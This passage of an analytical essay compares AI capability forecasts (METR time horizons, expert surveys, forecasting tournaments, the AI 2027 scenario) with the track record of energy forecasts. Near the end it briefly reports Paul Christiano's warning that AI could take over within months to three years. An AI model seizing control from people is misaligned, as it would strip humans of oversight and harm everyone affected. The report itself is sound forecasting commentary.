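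That forecast can also be checked roughly. The reasoning part has reached half its ceiling at its inflection point, so from then on it can at most double the total. Extending the sample's last horizon at one doubling every 196 days gives about 6 hours in June 2026. If the base part had little left to add, the plateau could not be much above 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours, on harder tasks, is more than twice that.

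Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only if no major breakthrough occurred. This makes the two-part model hard to refute, because anyone can attribute continued growth to a new breakthrough afterwards. *The Limits to Growth* similarly allowed for major changes in the system. The two-part model is still useful because its forecast depends on whether developers will find another technique as productive as reasoning, a question METR's straight line leaves out.

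### Ceilings that come out too low

The failure of the single S-curve fits a more general pattern. Wagenvoort simulated the early parts of S-curves with known ceilings, added noise and applied standard fitting methods. The estimated ceilings tended to be too low, and the bias could persist even when the data covered 30% of the curve. The estimates also varied widely, so some would still be too high.

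The fitted growth rates and noise levels were nearly right, which suggests a way to correct the ceilings. The forecaster simulates many curves with the estimated growth and noise, fits each one, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall below the true ones, and raises the original estimate accordingly. When Wagenvoort did this for solar panels and electric cars, the corrected curves pointed to sustained growth.

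Underestimating the ceiling also puts the inflection point too early, and the formula for Hubbert's peak date gives the size of the error. On the reconstructed curve, the horizon is 105 minutes at the inflection point, half of the 210-minute ceiling. With a ceiling ten times as high and the same early growth rate, the curve would reach its inflection point ln(19)/0.008 days later, or about a year. So correcting even a tenfold error in the ceiling would have moved the predicted slowdown only to mid-2026. The correction is a reason to distrust an early estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is far away. It also assumes that the data follow an S-curve.

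Hubbert's 1956 forecast mostly avoids this problem, because he took the total from geologists instead of fitting it to production. The United States had by then extracted only 26–35% of the totals he considered, so a fit to production alone would probably have put the total too low. Kenneth Deffeyes's straight-line method was directly exposed to this bias because it estimated the total from production.

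METR avoids fitting an S-curve for a related reason. Small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't support assuming that there is none.

### How long does an unexplained trend last?

Even if the data can't show when the trend will end, we may be able to estimate it from the trend's age. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes assuming by default that a trend nobody understands has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has.

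The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life already over is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend of age *a* lasts at least *r* more years only if that fraction is at most *a*/(*a* + *r*), so:

chance of lasting at least *r* more years = *a*/(*a* + *r*)

When *r* equals *a*, the chance is one half. Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it lasts another two years is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%, as he says. The trend's median remaining life is seven years. Alexander says it should last that long "on average", but the average is infinite because the distribution includes some extremely long lifetimes. The 90% interval for the remaining life runs from about four months to 133 years.

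The rule would have helped energy forecasters. In 1972, Dupree and West extrapolated 20 years of growth in American energy use for another 28, to 2000. Under the rule, a 20-year-old trend has a 20/48, or 42%, chance of lasting another 28 years, so a break before 2000 was more likely than not.

But the answer depends on which start date the forecaster chooses. If the trend began with the first reasoning models in 2024, it is two years old and has a 50% chance of ending within two years. If it began with AlexNet in 2012, the chance is 12.5%. If a change in growth rate counts as an end, METR's seven-month trend has already ended, because growth sped up. The rule gives the chance that a trend will change, but not whether growth will speed up or slow down.

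People also notice a trend once it has produced something striking, rather than at a random moment, and that may be late in the trend's life. The rule is meant for cases of complete ignorance, as Alexander accepts, but forecasters know quite a lot about AI's inputs, including the data centres under construction and the limit on developers' shares of the world's chips. That knowledge makes a sudden stop in 2027 less likely than the rule implies, and a slowdown in the years after that more likely.

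### An error range from METR's own data

Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula uses both a trend's age and how erratic its growth has been. It requires a value for each year. The 2019 figure below comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and the others come from METR's estimates on its January 2026 tasks.

| Early in | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---:|
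| 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| 2024 | GPT-4, November 2023 version | 3.6 minutes |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The models came out exactly a year apart, or four years apart for the first two. The real gaps differ by some weeks, and the 2024 entry had been out for several months.
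- Growth from 2019 to 2023 was the same each year. This hides any ups and downs in that period and makes the trend look steadier than it was.
- GPT-2's horizon, measured with older tasks, is comparable with the rest, and every measurement is exact.
- Yearly shocks are independent, follow a bell curve and keep the same typical size, and the underlying growth rate never changes.

The seven yearly changes in METR's series average 1.43 in natural logarithms, or 4.2-fold growth a year. Their standard deviation is 0.94, about six times the volatility of solar module costs, which was 0.15.

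With *m* = 7 past changes and a forecast *τ* = 2 years ahead, the formula (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*) gives 1.5 × 2.57, or 3.86. Multiplying its square root by 0.94 gives a typical error of 1.84 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of 6.3. A 90% interval extends 1.645 times this logarithmic error on either side of the forecast.

| Forecast for | Central forecast | Typical error | 90% interval |
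|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early 2028 | 210 hours | factor of 6.3 | 10 to 4,300 hours |
| Early 2030 | 3,600 hours | factor of 18 | 32 to 410,000 hours |

A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the interval for 2030 runs from less than a week to about two centuries of work. The bottom of the 2028 interval is already out of date. The formula allows horizons to fall, even though the best model's record on a fixed set of tasks can't.

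Fast growth makes these wide intervals more useful for predicting dates. At 4.2-fold growth a year, a factor of 6.3 is about 1.3 years of progress, and a factor of 18 is about two years. A prediction from the trend, made about four years ahead, of when AI would reach a given horizon would typically be two years early or late.

Some of the measured volatility is noise, which makes the intervals too wide, but spreading the early growth evenly and ignoring any carry-over between shocks make them too narrow. The formula doesn't account for a break unlike any in the data, such as a collapse in funding. Using only the years since 2023 would leave three changes, so the formula would divide by zero and give no finite error.

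### Equal multiples are not equal steps

A barrel of oil was the same amount in 2019 as in 1956, but a doubling of the time horizon may represent a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. Drew Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of METR's tasks from which AIs had solved it, then compared difficulty with the time people needed. In METR's formula, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. The two researchers allowed the relationship to curve and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, which is why going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is an easy step for AIs.

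Their version was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit, mainly for AIs with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these AIs, the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and one of their results partly supports it. They gave each AI an ability score that has no units of time. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly. METR's straight line passes over the flat stretch, so its chart seems to track ability well even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

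The match may not hold for tasks longer than about 30 hours. If difficulty hardly rises between 30-hour and 300-hour tasks, a small improvement in AI could multiply the horizon by ten. If it rises steeply, horizons could seem to level off while AIs keep improving at the same pace, so an S-curve in METR's chart could come entirely from how difficulty rises with task length.

The human times are another weak point. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that most of the original tasks had only about three successful human timings, from people recruited largely through METR's network and paid by the hour. When METR compared contractors with the engineers who maintained its code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

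If specialists were faster by the same factor on every task, only the level of the trend would change, not its growth rate. Witkin argues that they would save proportionally more time on long tasks, which would change the growth rate too. Suppose specialists are no faster on 4-minute tasks but five times faster on 5-hour tasks. Measured by specialists' times, progress from 4 minutes to 5 hours becomes progress from 4 minutes to 1 hour. That is 3.9 doublings instead of 6.2, so a seven-month doubling time becomes eleven months.

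ErnestScribbler could not test for the opposite bias, in which METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. That would make long tasks look too short and growth look too slow. Timing more people on long tasks would help test for both biases, but in January 2026 METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest.

### Has progress sped up?

Measures that don't use human times offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined METR's horizons alongside three other measures: a general index of benchmark results, an index of mathematics tests and one based on unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and scored how well each curve predicted later data, mainly over the next six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the process.

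Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test can't identify the exact growth rate. Six-month predictions also reveal little about which curve would hold for four years.

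Epoch AI agrees with Ge and colleagues that reasoning explains much of the recent progress, but they differ on whether its contribution will soon run out. The data up to November 2026 favour continued fast growth, but they can't show how long it will last.

Progress on the machine-learning problems showed no acceleration. In that test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on. The series also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

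METR's November update included some tasks that are harder to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At 80% reliability, the time horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The inferred horizons were converted from a general index rather than measured by METR, so the conversion may explain some of the gap.

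If horizons on real work doubled as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026. Four months is a short record, about the time one doubling takes on METR's trend. If the slower growth continues, the delay will keep growing, and a forecaster who only adds a fixed delay to the benchmark trend will still expect automated research too early.

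## AI timelines from surveys, tournaments and scenarios

A rising benchmark score doesn't show when AI will be able to do people's jobs, so forecasters also rely on human judgement. Researchers have surveyed AI specialists about this since the early 2010s, and enough of the predicted events have happened to score some of their answers. Most forecasters underestimated AI's technical progress, but several overestimated how strongly the public and governments would react to it.

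### When researchers expect human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes the first two rounds, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the third.

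| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The median barely moved in six years, then dropped by 13 years in a single year. The most likely reason is that ChatGPT came out between the last two rounds. Sarma and colleagues ask whether respondents were reacting to real progress or following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15–25 years away. A fixed habit would have kept the last column constant, but it fell by almost half.

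The wording of the question affected the answers more than the year of the survey did. In 2016, after a list of questions about particular jobs, Grace also asked when machines could take over every occupation. She meant this as another way of asking the same thing, but the median answer was 2138, 77 years later than for the other wording. In 2023 the gap was still 69 years. Alexander suggests that many respondents had never considered the question and made up an answer on the spot.

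*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey in which respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000. The median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2040, earlier than in any of the AI Impacts rounds, but a few very distant answers raised the mean to 2081. The older survey sampled different groups, including people at a conference on general AI, so comparing it with the AI Impacts rounds doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic before 2016.

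### Milestones that came early

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones. When Alexander graded them in 2023, six had come earlier than the median forecast, and six had come later or were overdue. Respondents had correctly predicted that AI would write good high-school history essays in 2023. Only one milestone, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, was late enough to fall outside their 90% interval.

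The 2022 respondents answered the same questions much less accurately. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than they had predicted. Any milestone reached by then was bound to be early, because the earliest date they gave for any of them was 2024. But they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. AI had reached three of them before the survey began, including professional-level poker in 2019. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, reached five that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

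Alexander's explanation is that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable, such as a few years for a moderately hard task and 50 for a very hard one. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. If people always say "in about six years", they will eventually be right, so some of the accuracy of the 2016 predictions was probably luck.

The 2016 forecasts also look worse now than they did in 2023, when nobody could yet score the most distant ones. Respondents had expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. In December 2024, according to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*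 reports that AI agents at OpenAI resolved one of them in September 2026, less than two years after that forecast.

### Specialists and superforecasters

A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

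| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Language models generally improved faster than expected, which affected all four results. The evidence therefore favours the specialists by much less than the ratio of about 65 to one that comes from multiplying the probabilities as if the tests were independent.

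Specialists were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and on that subject their forecasts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists may expect more progress in their own field than outsiders do, whether or not that progress happens.

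Individuals in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Forecasts can also look unbiased overall because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a forecasting website and found no overall bias, but forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing hardware and the number of research papers. The largest hardware errors came from a temporary rise in chip prices.

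### A panel that keeps falling behind

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a fixed panel of specialists and superforecasters repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the first results, in which the median specialist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The middle half of the specialists gave between 30% and 81%. If AI did this in 2026, it would count against the forecasts of 10%, but it wouldn't prove a 60% forecast wrong.

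Late in 2025, the median specialist expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a new OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The model therefore beat the 2026 forecast by about three.

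In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), specialists forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. They expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed. They didn't expect it to reach eight hours until around 2030. Their forecasts imply a doubling time of about seven months for the rest of 2026 and about three years after that. The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts were similar in that they started from updated figures and then projected a sudden slowdown.

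The same survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Specialists and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for specialists and 2047 for superforecasters. The specialists' answers therefore imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%). Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if we interpolate between 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers.

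Such answers can easily mislead. The panel's organisers first reported another of them as a 23% probability that AI would match a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030. They corrected this after criticism, as a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* records. Specialists had predicted that 23% of panel members would choose that scenario as the closest match. Someone could be certain that the scenario won't happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to choose it.

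### A one-year test with 421 forecasters

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. It recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish. Epoch AI published the results with the survey's organisers.

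| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
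| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but the nearly perfect one for FrontierMath involved some luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10 points too high.

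The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, with about half of the error coming from the starting figure and half from the growth rate. The starting figure was out of date, as the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. This explains a factor of about 1.4. Forecasters also expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew 4.8-fold, which explains another factor of 1.4.

Forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and only 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score the forecast.

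About a third of respondents gave 80% intervals. On average, 81% of these intervals contained the outcome for the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue. The benchmark result is encouraging, but it comes from only five related tests, regardless of how many people answered.

People who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was also almost unrelated to people's views of long-run risk.

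This makes it hard to judge a forecaster's date for human-level AI from a good short-run record. Suppose two people both forecast an AI score of 40% on FrontierMath. One thinks such scores track the ability to do research and expects human-level AI in 2030, while the other thinks they miss most of what researchers do and expects it in 2050. An actual score of 40.7% supports both dates equally. To tell which date is more likely, we need a short-run question on which the two disagree, such as how much AI will speed up research at AI companies over the next year.

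### *AI 2027* as a scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company month by month as AI automates programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the writers wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. They accepted that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but thought it was valuable to work out specific possibilities.

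The writers supported the timing with simulations. One method extended METR's trend until AI reached the time horizon needed for a "superhuman coder". One of the two main forecasters put that horizon at 10 years of work and the other at 1.5 months, an 80-fold difference that moves the date by only about two years if the horizon doubles every four months. The shape of the curve mattered more. The forecasters gave about 40% weight to growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Curves of this type that fitted past data equally well could put the 2030 horizon at a few months or at infinity.

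The year 2027 was closer to the writers' mode, the single most likely year, than to their median, though many readers took it for the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and smaller chances to each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is in 2029. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, lists the median dates of two of the writers for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row adds the shift of about a year and a half reported in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

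| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In November 2026 they brought their dates forward again. By then they had moved the dates both earlier and later, unlike the International Energy Agency, which kept raising its solar forecasts. This is a good sign, because forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. But shifts of several years within months show how much the dates depend on the latest measurements and on judgement. In April, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon required for fully automated coding from three years to one because a new model seemed so impressive. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the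 date forward by about six months.

By August the group had three methods, one based on time horizons, one on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project considered somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs to all three, and acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

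The scenario's predictions are specific enough to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that it had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI's yearly revenue would be $18 billion at the end of 2025, slightly below the actual rate of about $20 billion. They estimated that overall progress was at 65% of the predicted pace, but that figure depends on how they combined the results. They averaged by category, while a plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, partly because 7 of the 15 concerned computing power. The August update put the pace at 70–90%.

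The scenario did worse on politics. In it, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently didn't happen, and its largest measured error was overestimating public attention to AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical forecasts, including those about chatbots and the size of the largest training run in 2024, mostly held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. A forecaster with a strong technical record may therefore be a poor guide to whether governments will slow AI down. The AI Futures Project now leaves that question out by making its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible.

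### The spread of dates in late 2026

Several well-known forecasters shortened their AI timelines in November 2026, after METR estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research considerably. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the reactions. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, now expects it by 2030. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave a longer timeline in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

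| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Rapid self-improvement produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2047 |
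| Forecasting Research Institute, specialists | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 |

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on human feedback, gave no arrival date but warned of a high risk that AI will take over within three years. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks a takeover could happen within 6–12 months.

Some of the spread comes from different definitions and dates. The panel answered in April and May, before AI's largest mathematical results and METR's November estimate. Forecasters also disagree about what faster AI research would lead to. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from medicine, law or business that takes years to collect. METR's report gives people who already expected this obstacle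 no new evidence about its size.

A good record of forecasting energy doesn't settle the matter either. Ramez Naam foresaw the fall in solar costs long before most people, but is sceptical of an AI "intelligence explosion" in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

### How the errors compare with those of energy experts

AI forecasters mostly underestimated technical progress, as experts did when they forecast wind and solar costs. Wind costs fell about three times as fast as the specialists surveyed in 2015 had predicted, and some AI forecasts were further off. In August 2025 Todd, who expected faster progress than most, forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, about a fifth of the way through the forecast period. These are among the worst misses, however, and the 421 forecasters' benchmark predictions for 2025 were much closer.

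Errors in AI forecasts can grow quickly. The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 after one year. If solar additions were growing by 30% a year, a forecast that assumed no growth would take about two and a half years to be that far off.

Forecasts that depended on public attention or political decisions were more often too high, as American nuclear forecasts had been. The median forecast of public concern about technology in 2025 was about three times too high. The nuclear forecasts of 1972 were at least eight times too high, but they were for 28 years ahead, and no AI survey is old enough to be checked over that long a period.

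## How far the energy record applies to AI

The table below lists the main energy forecasts alongside several AI forecasts. A forecast can have the wrong starting level, growth rate or curve shape.

| Forecast | Method | Years ahead | Direction of error | Kind of error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American oil output, 1956 | Curve with a fixed total | 14 to the peak, 63 to 2019 | Peak right, later output far too low | Shape | New drilling methods opened up dense rock |
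| Exhaustion of six fuels and metals, 1972 | Fixed reserves, growing use | 9–22 | Too early | Level and rate | Reserves grew |
| American energy use, 1972 | Trend | 28 | 95% too high | Rate | Efficiency rose and the economy slowed |
| American nuclear capacity, 1972 | Official forecast | 28 | 8–15 times too high | Rate | Slower demand and rising costs |
| Oil price, 1973 | Scenarios | About 2 | Far too low | Shape | Planners underestimated the disruption |
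| Electricity for the internet, 1999 | Rough count of devices | 10 | Far too high | Level | Inflated estimates of power per device |
| Coal use in RCP8.5, 2011 | Scenario | Up to 89 | Too high so far | Rate | Modellers treated coal resources as reserves |
| Solar capacity, 2015 | Scenario model | 35 | Too low | Rate | The model probably limited growth |
| Wind costs, 2015 | Expert survey | 15 | Costs too high | Rate | Larger turbines and auctions |
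| Data centre electricity, 2016 | Count of equipment | 4 | Too low | Shape | AI servers |
| AI training compute, 2018 | Trend | 8 | 400,000 times too high | Shape | Early growth probably used spare capacity |
| AI solving a famous mathematics problem, 2024 | Expert survey | 30 | About 28 years too late | Rate | Progress was faster than experts expected |
| AI company revenue, 2025 | Survey | 1 | 1.9 times too low | Level and rate | Outdated starting figure and faster growth |
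| AI time horizon, early 2026 | Fitted S-curve | Under 1 | Too low | Shape | Early data gave too low a ceiling |

These cases are not a fair sample, because many became well known by failing. Few people write about the ten-year forecasts of electricity sales that came close. To learn how often forecasts succeed, researchers have to go through whole documents and check every forecast they can.

### What systematic reviews found

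Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked about 300 forecasts. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they were based on numerical data rather than opinion, and when they were short-range rather than long-range.

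Mullins, one of the co-authors, then studied forecasts made at least ten years ahead. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth*, and established the outcome of 435. A forecast usually counted as correct if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait, so an event forecast for ten years ahead could happen up to three years early or late.

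| Group | Forecasts checked | Hit rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| *By method* | | |
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Computer models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Expert panels | 61 | 16% |
| *By subject* | | |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |

Energy forecasts did slightly worse than technology forecasts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Mullins estimated that random guesses would be right 21% of the time. At that rate, a guesser would have about a 12% chance of getting at least 10 of the 32 energy forecasts right, so the sample is only weak evidence that energy forecasters did better than guessing.

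The trend forecasts' higher hit rate is also less impressive than it looks, because they addressed easier questions than the expert forecasts did. Half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, which changes slowly. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, whose panel was predicting such things as general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases.

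The two reviews' findings conflict on what experts are good at. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will happen, and numerical methods are best at predicting when. But after Mullins removed outliers from the 2018 sample, only a third of the events experts predicted had happened at all, compared with two-thirds of those predicted from numerical trends.

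Mullins found that forecasts were no less accurate at longer horizons, with hit rates of 33–37% throughout. But a forecast counted as a hit if its error was within 30% of the horizon, which allows three years on a ten-year forecast and nine on a thirty-year one. A constant hit rate therefore suggests that errors in years grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. If AI timelines behaved like this sample, only about a third of events forecast to happen in ten years would happen in 7 to 13 years.

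Both reviews found that events were as likely to come early as late. But the 2018 study's result covers only the 236 forecasts for which Mullins could calculate an error in years. It leaves out another 187, including forecasts of events that still hadn't happened, so it probably understates how often forecasters expected events too soon.

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the 2018 study for a grantmaking organisation. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concludes from it that past exercises teach little, because their forecasts were often vague, rarely came with probabilities and usually had no simple method to compare them with. For example, nobody can say whether a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 came true. Muehlhauser also finds the random-guess baselines in both reviews unconvincing.

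Energy forecasts avoid some of these problems. Governments measure barrels and kilowatt-hours every year, and researchers can compare an official projection with a simple trend or an assumption of no change. This makes the energy record more informative than most forecasting records, even though its best-known cases are a biased selection.

Forecasts about computers have a better record than most. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that two futurists had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half had arrived by 2000, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were unusually accurate, but could not explain why. This is probably because computing became cheaper at a steady rate for decades. That trend is a better basis for forecasting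 hardware prices than for forecasting what AI will be able to do with the hardware.

### Solar panels, reactors or oil wells

People who expect fast AI progress often compare sceptics to the International Energy Agency, which kept expecting solar growth to stop. Sceptics reply that extending a trend can produce nonsense. *Two ways to go wrong in predicting AI*, a Vox article (Piper, 2024), gives the example of a baby who would reach 7.5 trillion pounds if its early growth continued. Piper thinks that neither comparison can settle the matter and that forecasters have to study the details, such as how factories make solar panels cheaper.

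Simple cost formulas that contain no information about factories predicted energy costs better than specialists did. Details about a technology matter more for deciding which trends to trust, since a forecaster in 1970 needed some reason to expect steady progress from solar panels but not from reactors.

Astral Codex Ten favours extrapolating the trend. It ranks three premature forecasts of levelling off, with the S-curve fitted to METR's data first, the solar projections second and United Nations birth-rate projections third. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, the United Nations kept predicting that the decline would slow. The list contains only failed forecasts, so it excludes the California planners who correctly predicted slower growth in electricity demand and the people who doubted that 1,000 reactors would open by 2000.

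The best argument for comparing AI to solar power is that both depend on mass production. Factories make AI chips in large numbers and improve them with each generation, and developers release new models every few months, so both get frequent chances to learn. AI forecasters have also recently made errors like those in solar forecasts, repeatedly starting from the latest results and projecting a slowdown. But solar additions are falling in 2026, so the comparison no longer implies endless growth.

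Building data centres for AI resembles building nuclear reactors. The largest training runs need data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build. Companies order them based on demand forecasts, as utilities once ordered reactors, and depend on investors, power supplies and public consent. A financial crisis or a serious accident could stop many projects at once. However, reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them, while computing still gets cheaper every year. A half-built reactor is also useless, but chips bought for one AI model can run another.

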